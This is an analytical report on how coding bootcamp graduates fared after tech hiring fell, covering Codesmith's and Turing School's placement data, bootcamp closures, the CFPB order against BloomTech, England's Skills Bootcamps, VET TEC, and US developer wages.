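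The part-time placement rate is also hard to interpret because it is unclear whether it counts graduates who weren't looking for a new job. Codesmith says that 23.5% of the 2023 part-time graduates were not seeking work in the field, often because they were staying with their current employer, and that this is a key reason the rate was only 60%. This would help explain the rate only if the school included these people in the total, in which case 78% of those who wanted a new job found one. If the school had already excluded them, as CIRR's rules allow for students who declare their intentions before the course, only 46% of all part-time graduates found one. For 2022, Codesmith put the share of part-time students who joined for "self-enrichment" at about 6%, so excluding them would have changed the rate much less.

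There is also some doubt about how many people the 2023 results cover. Codesmith's article mentions 1,152 graduates, 38% more than the 836 in the 2022 reports. The two counts may cover different groups, but such a rise would be surprising for a school in a shrinking market. Novati, citing the California filing, says that enrolment fell by more than half.

CIRR now lists only three schools on its website. Codesmith has had a seat on its board since May 2022. Novati says that a former head of marketing at Codesmith updated the latest CIRR standard, and he criticises the standard for adding reasons to exclude graduates. CIRR encourages all its members to join the board, so the seat is not improper, but the schools have a direct interest in the rules. Codesmith says other schools left because the standards were so demanding. Because they left, applicants can no longer use CIRR to compare Codesmith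 with most of its rivals.

### The dispute with Michael Novati

Novati has a business interest in this subject. He co-founded Formation, which prepares software engineers for interviews, and he moderates r/codingbootcamp, the Reddit forum where he makes many of his criticisms. He discloses the business but says it does not compete with bootcamps because its customers already have experience as engineers. Until 2022 Formation accepted people with any amount of engineering experience. In 2023 it generally required at least one year, and from 2024 at least two.

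Lofgren regards Formation as a competitor of Codesmith and accuses Novati of running a campaign to damage the school. His team counted 425 negative posts about Codesmith over 487 days. Lofgren is not neutral either, as he interviewed the school's leaders and openly takes their side.

Novati's main complaint about outcomes is that Codesmith publishes the flattering numbers and withholds the others. The *Early Look* gave salaries but no placement rate, and the 2025 article gave only the twelve-month rate. He argues that a 43% chance of a job within six months is a poor return on $22,500 tuition, especially for a school that compares itself with elite graduate programmes.

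At the time of the *Early Look*, Codesmith said it could not release the percentage hired until the audit was complete. In the later article, it argued that hiring now takes longer and that comparisons with the boom are unfair. CIRR was also moving towards full-year reporting, according to its *Real Data From Schools Committed to Transparency*. A twelve-month rate is useful in a slow market, but CIRR's template still includes the 180-day rate, and Codesmith could have published both. In its 2023 FAQ, the school had praised CIRR's "very rigid" 180-day limit and said other programmes were tempted to adopt more flexible standards.

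Novati also alleges that some graduates get interviews by presenting unpaid course projects as work experience. Lofgren obtained the school's written résumé guidance and says it tells students not to present these projects as jobs at a company. Codesmith says it excluded the projects when it checked LinkedIn for the 2023 results. Excluding them keeps course projects from being counted as jobs in the placement rate, but it doesn't show how accurately graduates described themselves to employers.

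The school's former and current chief executives told Lofgren that revenue had fallen about 80% from a peak of $23.5 million, and they estimated that Reddit posts caused roughly half of the decline. The posts may well have discouraged applicants, but so would the drop in the six-month placement rate, which had halved since 2021.

### Selective admission and prior experience

Both sides agree that Codesmith's students were unusually promising to begin with. Applicants have a technical and a non-technical interview, and the school assesses their communication, problem-solving and knowledge of JavaScript. Lofgren calls this screening the "trick" behind the high placement rates and says the course is not really for complete beginners. Novati says nearly all the students had been to college, mostly to good ones. He also cites a median salary before the course of about $70,000 among people who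 had recently received offers, based on figures passed on by a student. The Nashville web developers who found work in 2023 had previously earned a median of $42,380.

Codesmith's graduates also tend to get more senior jobs. The school classified 77% of their 2023 offers as mid-level and only 7% as junior. Among the full-time graduates of 2022 who found work, 8.7% had the title of senior software engineer. For a beginner at a less selective school, the $65,000 median in Nashville is probably a better guide to pay than $110,000, at least in that region.

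The decline in Codesmith's placement rate is more relevant to other bootcamps than the rate itself. If carefully chosen students with good earlier careers had this much more trouble finding work, beginners elsewhere probably had more trouble too. But changes at Codesmith may also have contributed to the decline. Its staff fell from about 70 to 15 after two rounds of layoffs and other departures, which may have reduced the help available to job seekers. A school with fewer applicants may also have to admit weaker ones.

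Launch School is a partial comparison, because its students also have to prove themselves before the final, job-focused stage. Novati puts its six-month placement rate at 70–75% for 2023, down from above 90%. A fall of that size at another selective school suggests that the weaker job market caused much of Codesmith's decline. Codesmith's six-month rate fell further, though, and problems within the school may account for some of the difference.

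## Turing School and the wave of closures

Turing School of Software and Design is a non-profit bootcamp based in Denver that paused new enrolment in April 2025. Its courses were longer than most. According to Career Karma, students spent seven months learning either front-end work (the part of a program that users see) or back-end work (the code behind it). From 2018 the school published quarterly reports on its alumni's new jobs, which show the fall in hiring in more detail than a yearly placement rate can.

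Turing School's *2021 Q2 Jobs and Hiring Report* (2021) lists 90 graduates and 84 jobs accepted by alumni in the second quarter of 2021. Another seven people left the course early for jobs in the industry, bringing the total to 91, the highest in the school's history. Hiring was still strong in the first quarter of 2022, when 80 students graduated and alumni took 78 jobs, according to the school's *Q1 2022 Jobs and Hiring Report* (2022). By the third quarter of 2023, the school had 93 graduates and only 39 new hires, according to its *Q3 2023 Jobs and Hiring Report* (2023). The *2021 Q1 Jobs and Hiring Report* (2021) is the source for the earlier quarter in the table.

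| Quarter | Graduates | Jobs accepted | Median days from graduation to job | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2021 | 99 | 83 | 118 | $75,750 (median) |
| April–June 2021 | 90 | 84 | 47 | $77,000 (median) |
| July–September 2023 | 93 | 39 | 119 | $75,500 (average) |

### Why 39 jobs for 93 graduates is not a placement rate of 42%

At least 20 of the 39 people who found work in the third quarter of 2023 had been out of school for 119 days or more when they were hired, so they must have graduated before the 92-day quarter began. At most 19 of that quarter's 93 graduates, about a fifth, can therefore have found a job by the end of September, though some of the others will have found one later. The 2021 reports give salaries only for "first time hires", which suggests that their job totals include some alumni who were changing employers.

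Dividing jobs by graduates is especially misleading when searches are getting longer. Suppose 90 people graduate every quarter and all of them start work the next quarter. If searches then lengthen from one quarter to two, nobody starts work for one quarter, even though every graduate still gets a job. The opposite happens in a recovery, when earlier graduates who were still looking find work alongside the new ones and the total looks better than any one class's results.

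Turing was in a recovery of that kind in early 2021. People who found jobs that winter had waited a median of 118 days, probably because many of them had graduated during the pandemic slowdown. The median was nearly the same in the third quarter of 2023, at 119 days. The median of 47 days the following spring came from one very good quarter, so comparing it with the 2023 figure exaggerates how much longer searches had become.

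The number of jobs is better evidence of the downturn. Alumni took 83, 84 and 78 jobs in the three boom quarters and 39 in the summer of 2023, while the number of graduates hardly changed. If everyone who graduated that summer wanted a job and no one gave up looking, the number of alumni looking for work grew by about 54 in three months, compared with about six in the spring of 2021.

Starting pay seems to have fallen much less than hiring, though the figures are not strictly comparable. A few high salaries can pull an average above the median, so typical pay may have fallen more than the table suggests.

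### Turing's last two years of enrolment

Turing said in its report on the third quarter of 2023 that it was "committed to continuing to publish" the quarterly figures. Its outcomes page lists only one later report, for the fourth quarter of that year, and its CIRR reports end with the second half of 2020.

Late in 2024 the school's founder, Jeff Casimir, counted the graduates again and published the results in a separate post, *Tech Jobs After Turing (2024)*. The 65%, 71% and 85% in his companion essay are examples, not Turing's placement rates.

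In that essay, Turing reports that many graduates had taken paid internships, while others had short contracts, unpaid work or related jobs such as technical writing. Casimir writes that the majority had become full-time software developers, though he seems to mean the majority of those who had found technical work. People who spent more than 20 hours a week on their search generally got interviews within 60 to 120 days. Doubling those hours didn't speed up the search much, but cutting back slowed it a great deal, which was a problem for graduates who had taken a part-time job to pay the bills.

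Personal contacts mattered at Turing even when jobs were plentiful. In the second quarter of 2021, 37% of placements came through an introduction by staff or alumni. Casimir later told Course Report that graduates who applied for advertised junior jobs were wasting their time, because each advertisement drew more than 500 candidates within days. In December 2024 he said in Work Shift's *Market Realities Upend Tech Training* that people with experience or a degree from a top school could still find openings through referrals, but that those who had the skill and no such connections were "out of luck". Career changers are more likely than most applicants to lack such connections.

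At the end of 2024, Turing School told alumni that it was struggling with enrolment and money, and that it would decide on 17 January 2025 whether to continue. The school's *Turing's Path Forward* (2025) announced that it would stay open, citing better hiring, donations from alumni and progress towards approval for federal student loans and grants. Less than three months later, on 15 April, the school paused new enrolment. The notice gives no reason, but the previous winter's problems are the likely cause.

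### Other schools that closed

Many other bootcamps stopped taking students after tech hiring fell. The table gives the date each one closed, stopped enrolling or announced its exit, and the main reason it gave.

| School | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alchemy Code Lab | early 2023 | Applicants worried by tech layoffs |
| Codeup | December 2023 | None given publicly at the time |
| Epicodus | January 2024 | Collapse in enrolment |
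| Momentum Learning | March 2024 | Weak demand for workers, and AI |
| Launch Academy | May 2024 | Falling placements |
| 2U | December 2024 | Fewer entry-level jobs, cheaper courses, AI |
| Kenzie Academy | after 2021 | High costs, cheaper courses, AI |

Some websites also say that General Assembly, one of the best-known bootcamps, has shut down. It was still operating in 2024, when its senior manager of outcomes joined a Course Report careers panel. Claims that it has closed since need confirmation from the school.

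### Fewer jobs, fewer applicants and weak finances

Bootcamps closed because their graduates couldn't find work, because too few people applied, or because they cost too much to run. Only the first reason is directly about graduates, but most schools probably had more than one of these problems, since bad results put off applicants and small classes lose money.

Launch Academy in Boston is the clearest case of a school that stopped because of poor placements. Its placement rate had fallen from 90% to below 60%, according to Slashdot's *Tech Job Slump Hits Coding Bootcamp Graduates as AI Reshapes Industry*, a summary of a New York Times story. The summary also cites data from CompTIA, a trade association, showing that American listings for software developers had fallen by 56% since 2019, and entry-level listings by 67%. Launch's founder, Dan Pickett, told Monsanto (2024), in *Has the software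 boot camp craze faltered?*, that students were paying for a job and that schools that kept overfilling classes without jobs to offer did the industry "a disservice". Launch first said it was pausing temporarily, but Course Report's *Launch Academy is closed* confirms that it never reopened.

The immediate problem at Alchemy Code Lab in Portland, Oregon, was a lack of students. *Portland coding school Alchemy Code Lab closes* (Powell, 2023) reports that the school's classes had about 26 people each in 2019 and 17 in 2022. The January 2023 class had ten, and only five had signed up for February. At $24,000 each, five students would have brought in $120,000 for a 25-week course, compared with $624,000 from a class of 26.

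Applicants told Alchemy's chief executive, Marty Nelson, that they had read about the layoffs and were hesitant. They may have been reacting more to national headlines than to local conditions. Oregon's listings for jobs that involve coding had fallen by 22% since February 2022, but a state economist said listings for other kinds of work had fallen roughly as much. The share of Alchemy's graduates working in tech had already dropped from 94% in 2020 to 75% in 2021. A shortage of jobs probably doesn't explain that drop, since 2021 was a boom year.

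Enrolment collapsed a year later at Epicodus, which had been running for ten years. January was normally its busiest month, but Epicodus (2024) announced that its January 2024 class was less than a quarter the size of the previous January's. The school didn't have enough money to wait for a recovery, so it cancelled the classes due to start that week and a part-time class that had begun in October. It promised to finish teaching its more advanced students.

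Even a modest fall in applications can force a school to close. Eric Wise, who founded an earlier bootcamp and now sells a subscription course, told Monsanto that a big-name company cannot make money on a class of fewer than 20. He said that students were no longer willing to pay a premium price once graduates stopped finding jobs quickly.

Schools had also failed when the job market was good. In July 2017, Dev Bootcamp and The Iron Yard announced about a week apart that they would close. *Major Coding Bootcamps Going Out of Business* (Ravipati, 2017) reports that Dev Bootcamp had trained more than 3,000 people at six locations and that The Iron Yard had 15 campuses. Dev Bootcamp said it had never found a way to cover the daily costs of its campuses while keeping its teaching good and widely accessible. Its president told Quartz that course quality was not the problem.

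Both schools belonged to large education companies. Fortune (2017) reports that they had higher costs than small independent rivals and less funding than some venture-backed schools. Enrolment was still growing when Dev Bootcamp closed, so a closure on its own is weak evidence about how graduates are doing. The empty classes at Alchemy and Epicodus are better evidence of a change since 2017, though they mainly reflect what prospective students believed about the job market.

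Kenzie Academy in Indianapolis resembles the 2017 cases more closely. Southern New Hampshire University bought it in 2021 and then tried to make it profitable. Inside INdiana Business' *Indianapolis coding school Kenzie Academy to close* reports that the university blamed unsustainable expenses, competition from free or cheap courses and the rapid spread of AI. The closure eliminated 104 jobs, but enrolled students could finish their courses.

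2U had financial problems of its own. In 2019 it paid $750 million for Trilogy, which ran bootcamps under universities' names. It had just emerged from bankruptcy when it decided to replace the bootcamps with shorter courses. Its interim chief executive, Matt Norden, told Work Shift that long, intensive training no longer matched market demand.

Schools that blamed AI pointed to different effects. Axios' *Triangle coding bootcamp closes, citing AI* (2024) reports that Jessica Mitsch Homes, a co-founder of Momentum Learning, cited its effect on entry-level coding jobs. Norden also argued that AI, along with cheaper courses, had made it easier to learn the skills without a bootcamp, which could close schools even if employers hired as many beginners as before. These explanations also come from organisations with an interest in blaming something outside their control, so they are of little use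 for measuring how many junior jobs AI has removed.

### What students lost when a school closed

Nani Rios, 23, was a week and a half from finishing a web development course at Codeup in San Antonio when the school shut on 28 December 2023. She had previously worked only in retail. She told the San Antonio Report that she had borrowed $28,000 at 10% interest because the school promised to help her find a job or refund her money. She received a certificate but lost the placement service and the refund guarantee, and was updating her résumé and LinkedIn profile on her own.

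Her case is one example of a general weakness in refund guarantees. A guarantee protects a student who struggles to find work when most of her classmates succeed. But in a slump, many graduates may claim refunds just as new enrolment falls sharply, and the school may close before it can pay them.

Brock Green, who finished Codeup's data science course a month before the school closed, had financed about half of his $31,000 tuition. He said he could have learned the material elsewhere for free, and that he had paid for the school's connections with local employers. Most of Codeup's recent students were military veterans, whose benefits could cover tuition, but the closure could still hurt them financially. Poli Gonzalez had moved to the city for the course and signed an eight-month lease, and his housing allowance stopped when the school closed.

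State rules gave students some protection. A private trade school that closes in Oregon must either arrange for students to complete their training, which regulators call a teach-out, or refund them. If it does neither, students can apply to a fund that the schools pay into. The Texas regulator said it would try to arrange teach-outs at other schools before considering refunds. These measures help people who have not finished a course, but are less useful to someone like Green, who had completed his and lost the school's help with finding a job.

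A university's name on a course did not protect students either. Butrymowicz (2026) investigated IronCircle in *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt*. The company, which taught cybersecurity rather than coding, went into liquidation in June 2026. It had charged up to $18,900 and had more than 20 university partners, some of which earned millions of dollars from the arrangement. Christopher Collins, a former truck driver, trusted the course because the University of Central Florida offered it. He had agreed to pay about $5,500 even if he dropped out, and he kept receiving overdue-payment notices after the company cut off his classes.

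### Income share agreements and the BloomTech order

Income share agreements were supposed to protect students from this kind of loss, because graduates owe nothing until they have a job that pays enough. BloomTech, which opened in 2017 as Lambda School, had signed more than 11,000 of these agreements by the end of 2023. In April 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the school and its chief executive, Austen Allred, had deceived students about both the agreements and their chances of getting a job. The school and Allred settled without admitting or denying the findings.

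CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) sets out the terms. A graduate who earned more than $50,000 a year in a related job paid 17% of pre-tax income each month until making 24 payments or paying $30,000 in total. Graduates owed nothing in months when they earned less, and the obligation ended after five years. Students who paid in advance were usually charged $20,000.

On a steady salary, 24 payments come to 34% of a year's pay, so someone earning $50,000 would pay $17,000, less than the cash price. The agreement cost more than paying cash above a salary of about $58,800, and payments reached the cap at about $88,200. Graduates who completed their payments paid $24,000 on average, and the CFPB treated the $4,000 above the cash price as an undisclosed finance charge. A single missed payment put a graduate in default and made the whole $30,000 due at once.

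BloomTech sold many agreements to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each, though it told applicants that it did not get paid until they did. It earned far more from these early sales than from graduates' payments on the agreements it kept. After a sale, the school had much less financial reason to find that student a job. The low price also suggests that investors expected many students never to pay in full, though investors would also have wanted some discount for having to wait for their money.

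Between 2017 and 2019 BloomTech advertised that 86% of its students found jobs within six months, and from 2019 it advertised rates of at least 71%, but its reports to investors consistently put the rate closer to 50%. For 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%. Allred also announced a 100% placement rate for one class, then admitted in a private message that the sample was a single student.

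Almost all of these figures predate the fall in hiring, so they don't measure its effect. They suggest that many beginners struggled even in better years. BloomTech sought out people who knew no coding, and in 2020 nearly half of its students had neither a degree nor a professional qualification, unlike the typical bootcamp student.

The order cancelled the agreements of people who had graduated at least a year earlier and had made no payment in the previous twelve months. It also removed the finance charge for some graduates who had been paying but were not earning more than $70,000 in a qualifying job. Both measures applied only to agreements that BloomTech still owned, not to those investors had bought. The CFPB left this limit out of its press release.

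BloomTech paid a penalty of $64,235 and Allred paid $100,000. The CFPB had reduced the company's penalty from $5 million because the company could not afford more. The order also banned the school from lending, but since late 2021 it had been referring students to outside lenders for ordinary loans, which borrowers must repay whether or not they find a programming job.

BloomTech closed on 31 December 2025, according to the California Office of Student Assistance and Relief's *School Closure Information for Bloom Institute of Technology (“BloomTech”)*. Former students with a claim against the school may be able to use that claim as a defence against repaying their loans, and California residents can apply to a state fund for lost tuition.

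## Publicly funded bootcamps in England and for US veterans

Governments in England and the United States have held back part of some training companies' fees until a student finds work. England does this through Skills Bootcamps, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did it through VET TEC. The share of VET TEC graduates who found suitable work fell from 54% to 39% in two years, but it had already been falling during the hiring boom. England's digital courses had slightly worse results in 2023–24 than in 2021–22, though the definition of success includes much more than getting a new software job.

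### Skills Bootcamps in England

The Department for Education launched Skills Bootcamps in autumn 2020. The courses last up to 16 weeks, with a promised job interview at the end for eligible students. They train lorry drivers and builders as well as programmers. The figures below cover all the digital courses, which range from coding and data analysis to cyber security and digital marketing.

The 2023–24 results come from the Department for Education's *Skills bootcamps starts, completions and outcomes*. The results for the earlier years come from two CFE Research reports that the department commissioned, *Evaluation of Skills Bootcamps 2021–22 (Wave 2) Completions & Outcomes Report* (2024) and *Evaluation of Skills Bootcamps 2022–23 (Wave 3) Completions and Outcomes Report* (2025).

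| Financial year | Courses | Starts | Completed | Positive outcome (share of starts) | Positive outcome (share of completers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | All | 18,110 | 62% | 36% | 58% |
| 2022–23 | All | 42,340 | 65% | 37% | 56% |
| 2023–24 | All | 60,410 | 71% | 47% | 66% |
| 2021–22 | Digital | 10,896 | 66% | 34% | 51% |
| 2023–24 | Digital | 24,200 | 65% | 31% | 47% |

The programme's overall results improved, although those of its digital courses did not. Digital courses made up 60% of starts in 2021–22 and 40% two years later, as the programme expanded in fields with better results. For example, 69% of people who started a construction course in 2023–24 had a positive outcome. If the digital share had stayed at 60%, the overall rate of positive outcomes that year would have been about 42% instead of 47%.

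### What England counts as a positive outcome

A positive outcome can be a new job (including a part-time or temporary one), an apprenticeship, a new role or extra responsibilities with the same employer, or new opportunities for someone who is self-employed. According to CFE Research, a new job has to use the skills the course taught. An office worker who takes over her company's website after a coding course could also count, even though she wasn't hired as a developer.

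This matters because some students' employers pay part of the fee to train them for their current jobs. Across all subjects in 2023–24, these students' rate of positive outcomes was 40 percentage points higher than other students'. The rate was 35% for people without paid work when they started and 47% for all students. An unemployed person taking a digital course therefore probably had less than a 31% chance of a positive outcome, and an even smaller chance of getting a software job.

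Students who are not self-employed or sponsored by an employer count as having "completed" only if they finish the training and are offered a job interview. Leaving out those who finish without an offer makes the results in the last column of the table look better, so the share of starts is a safer measure.

The completion figures may be too high. Only about a quarter of the people CFE Research surveyed in each of the two earlier years said they had received an interview offer, while the official completion rates were 62% and 65%. Some of those surveyed had dropped out or weren't eligible, and some offers may have come later, but the gap is still large. Some respondents in 2022–23, particularly on digital courses, said there were too few relevant interviews.

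### Whether England's digital results worsened

Schools supply the data when they claim payment. In 2022–23 they received the last 20% of the fee only after submitting evidence of a positive outcome. Schools can record outcomes for up to six months after a course ends.

Students who started in 2021–22 had until about January 2023 at the latest to find work, so many were looking before the worst of the downturn. Those who started in 2023–24 were looking between 2023 and early 2025. The digital outcome rate for the later group was three percentage points lower as a share of starts and four points lower as a share of completers.

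A change that small could easily come from differences in the records. The department took some of the later data from a different source and classified some data courses under science and mathematics, although adding those courses back leaves the digital rate at about 31%. Some schools also introduced entry tests or favoured applicants with more education, which would tend to raise the rate and could hide a weaker job market. CFE Research warns against direct comparisons between years.

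Positive outcomes from England's digital courses clearly did not collapse the way placements did at Nashville Software School. The number of students getting new software jobs could still have fallen a good deal, if more gained extra responsibilities or found other digital work instead. The programme's first year, 2020–21, is not a useful baseline because, according to the Department for Education, participants reported their own outcomes and schools differed in whose outcomes they recorded. FE Week's *Skills bootcamp results missing in action* reports that in early data on a few thousand learners, half had no positive employment outcome. Final figures for 2024–25 are due in winter 2026–27.

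CFE Research also compared 546 participants from 2022–23 with 289 unsuccessful applicants. Since the course, 60% of participants had changed job title, compared with 33% of the unsuccessful applicants. This is weak evidence that the training caused the difference, since schools presumably picked the stronger candidates. The two groups had also chosen different subjects. Of the unsuccessful applicants, 82% had wanted a digital course, while 55% of participants had taken one. Another 26% of participants had trained as lorry drivers, and the previous year's lorry driving trainees had found work more easily.

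Employers' plans are more encouraging. CodeYourFuture, a non-profit that trains people for tech jobs, found that 48% of UK firms intend to employ more software developers over the next two years, according to The Global Recruiter's *Tech “Job-pocalypse” Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026). Another 38% plan no change, 7% have frozen hiring and 4% plan cuts. CodeYourFuture has an interest in showing demand for the people it trains. The plans also cover developers at every level, so a firm could carry them out without hiring beginners. For early-career candidates, engineering leaders ranked adaptability and willingness to learn above expertise in a particular programming language.

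### How VET TEC paid schools

VET TEC (Veteran Employment Through Technology Education Courses) was a pilot that ran from April 2019 to April 2024. It covered programming, software, data processing and related fields, so its graduates were not all aspiring developers. Graduates took about three months on average to finish their training.

*Veterans Employment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the payments. The VA paid a school 25% of the fee when a veteran started the course and 25% when the veteran completed it. It paid the other half only if the veteran found "meaningful employment" within 180 days. That meant a job in a career the course supported, a promotion in such a career, or self-employment that used the new skills. Schools could volunteer as "preferred providers", which had to refund the first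 half if a graduate did not find work. In return, the VA lifted its cap on their fees and its limit on the proportion of their students with subsidised tuition.

These terms shifted much of the cost of a bad job market from students to schools. Suppose a course costs $10,000. If 61% of graduates find work, an ordinary school receives an average of $8,050 per graduate and a preferred provider keeps $6,100. If 39% find work, the averages fall to $6,950 and $3,900.

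At preferred providers, 52% of completed courses led to meaningful employment, compared with 41% at other schools. Preferred providers had more money at stake, which may have made them try harder to place graduates or choose students more carefully. GAO also reports a lower completion rate for preferred providers, 65% against 76%, so some of the difference in employment may be because fewer of their weaker students finished. But both completion rates are below the 81% that GAO reports for the whole pilot, so it is unclear how they were calculated.

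### VET TEC's results by year

The later of GAO's *Veterans Employment* reports breaks the results down by US fiscal year, which begins in October. It appears to group courses by start date.

| Fiscal year | Courses completed | Led to meaningful employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (from April) | 95 | 61% |
| 2020 | 1,282 | 59% |
| 2021 | 1,947 | 54% |
| 2022 | 5,032 | 48% |
| 2023 | 5,365 | 39% |
| 2024 (to March) | 2,695 | 34% |

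The last figure is probably too low because GAO's data end in August 2024, when 1,091 graduates had finished less than 180 days earlier. Only 263 of them had reported a job. If all 1,091 belong to the 2024 group, the rate for the rest of that group is 41%, about the same as the year before.

The fall in hiring cannot explain the whole decline, since the employment rate was already dropping in 2021, when demand for programmers was high. VET TEC was also growing quickly. Congress raised its funding from $15 million a year to $45 million in January 2021, and to $125 million for fiscal year 2022. VA officials told GAO that they had not analysed the decline, but suggested that later students may have been less prepared, more may have chosen courses with poor graduation rates, and tech layoffs may have contributed. The number of graduates rose only 7% between 2022 and 2023, yet the employment rate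 fell by another nine percentage points. Layoffs and weaker hiring seem to explain that drop better than the scheme's growth does.

VET TEC's rate fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2023, a smaller decline than at some private schools. Codesmith's six-month rate roughly halved over the same period. The levels are not comparable, because the two count different kinds of job and VET TEC treats anyone who did not send in a form as jobless.

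### Three ways to calculate the employment rate

In 2022 the VA reported that about 66% of graduates found work. GAO's *Veterans Employment* (2022) objected that this calculation counted people who had finished less than 180 days earlier only if they had a job. GAO preferred to divide the number employed by the number who had completed a course, which gave 46%.

GAO's method has the opposite fault, because it counts people who have just begun their job search as failures. In May 2022, when the scheme was expanding, 30% of all its graduates had just begun theirs. A fairer test, which can be calculated from GAO's counts, includes only those who had finished at least 180 days earlier.

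| Method | May 2022 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| VA: omits recent graduates without jobs | 66% | 47% |
| GAO: all graduates | 46% | 44% |
| Only those who finished at least 180 days earlier | 61% | 46% |

These are running totals from the start of the pilot. GAO's preferred rate barely changed, which could lead a reader to think that veterans did as well after 2022 as before. The third method shows a fall of 15 points. (The 2022 report left out the few veterans who took more than one course, so the match is not exact.)

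The completion rate has a similar problem. It rose from 66% in 2022 to 81% by the end, mainly because many students were still on their courses in 2022. MeriTalk reports that 13% had dropped out at that point, close to the final figure of 12%.

### Pay, false claims and the new scheme

Veterans who found meaningful employment reported a median salary of $58,240 over the whole pilot. Their average salary was $64,576, compared with $62,491 for those who had found work by May 2022. These figures imply that veterans who found work later averaged about $65,400, roughly 5% more than the earlier group, before adjusting for inflation.

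The VA relied on a form that the veteran and the school both signed. Schools told GAO that some veterans found work but never returned the form, so the true employment rate was somewhat higher. But the payment rules gave schools a reason to invent jobs. One school employee pleaded guilty to wire fraud in a case involving fake offer letters and forged signatures. The VA removed two other training sites that claimed graduates were self-employed, after it found no matching businesses in state listings.

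Some veterans complained that schools withheld their certificates until the form had been submitted and the VA had paid. One said that a school had advertised a placement rate above 90%, but that more than half of the class were unemployed or had gone back to their old jobs. Only 115 people, less than 1% of those enrolled, commented on VET TEC through the VA's complaints system, so these accounts do not show how common such problems were.

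By December 2024 the VA had spent $261.6 million on the VET TEC pilot, or about $36,000 for each job that veterans reported. In January 2025 Congress authorised a new version of the programme, to run until September 2027. It keeps the three-stage payments but admits colleges and universities, which the pilot had excluded. The VA says it will require evidence of a veteran's job, such as pay stubs or an employment contract, before it makes the payment tied to employment.

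### Code Platoon

Code Platoon trains veterans, service members and military families as software engineers. Code Platoon (2024) reports that 61% of its 2024 graduates got tech jobs within six months, at a median starting salary of $80,000, and gives a one-year rate of 72%. The 72% presumably describes an earlier class, because the school published these results before anyone in the 2024 class had been out for a year.

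These are the school's own figures, and it does not say how many graduates they cover, how it collected them or what it counts as a tech job. They look much better than VET TEC's, but a single school that teaches only software engineering may well attract stronger applicants than a national scheme with dozens of providers. Code Platoon acknowledges a "slight dip" in both placement rates over the previous year but does not give the earlier rates.

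## What happened to pay for junior software engineers

Software developers' pay in the United States kept rising after 2022, but at most pay levels it rose slightly less than prices. Starting salaries for graduates of the bootcamps with usable records were flat or lower. Both changes were much smaller than the fall in the share of graduates who found work. Pay figures cover only people with jobs, so graduates who never find one don't lower the average.

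### Official wages for software and web developers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers and estimates pay for about 830 occupations each May. The table gives its estimates for software developers at several points in the pay range. The lowest-paid tenth of developers earn less than the 10th percentile. The 2022 figures come directly from the bureau. The 2025 figures come from *Local Salary Info for Software Developers*, a page on the federal careers site My Next Move, and the 2024 figures come from an earlier version of that page.

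| Software developers | May 2022 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change, 2022–25 | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $71,280 | $79,850 | $82,460 | +15.7% | +5.2% |
| 25th percentile | $96,790 | $103,050 | $105,210 | +8.7% | −1.2% |
| Median | $127,260 | $133,080 | $135,980 | +6.9% | −2.8% |
| 75th percentile | $161,480 | $169,000 | $171,980 | +6.5% | −3.2% |
| 90th percentile | $198,100 | $211,450 | $214,670 | +8.4% | −1.5% |

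May 2022 is a useful starting point because job advertisements had peaked only a few months earlier. The last column adjusts for the 10% rise in consumer prices over the next three years. The median developer's pay bought nearly 3% less in 2025 than in 2022. Only pay at the lowest percentile in the table clearly rose faster than prices.

Average pay for software developers grew more slowly after May 2022. Staffing Industry Analysts' *Computer and information systems manager is highest paid STEM occupation* gives an average of $120,990 for May 2021. A year later it was $132,930, a rise of 9.9%. Over the next three years it rose another 11.4%, to the $148,100 that WageDex, a site that republishes the official data, gives for May 2025. Average pay across all occupations rose 12.7% over those three years, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of $61,900 to the $69,770 in its *Occupational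 Employment and Wages* (2026). Developers' pay therefore grew slightly less than the average for all occupations, though it was still more than twice as high.

A longer comparison gives a similar result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage for software developers and testers together at $52.95 an hour in May 2020 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2020*) and $64.44 in May 2025 (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*). That is a rise of 22%, while prices rose by 25%. The Bureau changed its estimation method in 2021, so a difference this small may not reflect a real fall in pay after inflation.

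Web developers, whose work most bootcamps teach, are a much smaller group in these statistics and earn a good deal less. The 2025 wages below come from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, and the number of jobs comes from WageDex's *Web Developer Salary*. The 2024 figures come from Salary by Occupation's *Web Developers Pay Across the Range* and from *Web Developers salary*, on two other sites that republish the Bureau's data.

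| Web developers | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $48,560 | $48,100 | −0.9% | −3.2% |
| 25th percentile | $63,140 | $64,230 | +1.7% | −0.6% |
| Median | $90,930 | $92,650 | +1.9% | −0.5% |
| Number of jobs | 78,860 | 70,190 | −11.0% | |

The number of web developers fell by 11% in one year, while their median pay kept up with inflation almost exactly. Their average pay rose from $87,580 in May 2022 to $98,790 in May 2024 and then stopped rising. Employers seem to have cut jobs much more readily than salaries, although some of the apparent fall in jobs may come from sampling error or from firms giving the same work a different title.

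How a bootcamp graduate's salary compares with other developers' pay depends heavily on the job title used for the comparison. Nashville Software School's median starting salary of $65,000 is just above the 25th percentile for web developers but well below the 10th percentile for software developers. Codesmith's $110,000 is above the 25th percentile for software developers.

### Why the lowest percentiles are a poor guide to junior pay

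Some salary sites treat the bottom of the pay range as beginners' pay, as Salary by Occupation does when it labels the 10th percentile for web developers "Entry". But the Bureau's survey does not record experience, as WageDex points out, so the lowest-paid tenth includes experienced people in cheap places and leaves out beginners in expensive ones. In May 2022 the average software developer earned $234,540 in the San Jose area and $100,020 in nonmetropolitan Kansas.

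The 15.7% rise at the 10th percentile may even be a sign that employers were hiring fewer beginners. If employers had removed the lowest-paid 5% of developer jobs in 2022 and left everyone else's pay alone, the new 10th percentile would have been a wage that used to fall between the 14th and 15th. On a rough calculation from the 2022 figures, that would have raised the 10th percentile by about 11% and the median by less than 3%. The actual increases, 15.7% and 6.9%, were a similar distance apart.

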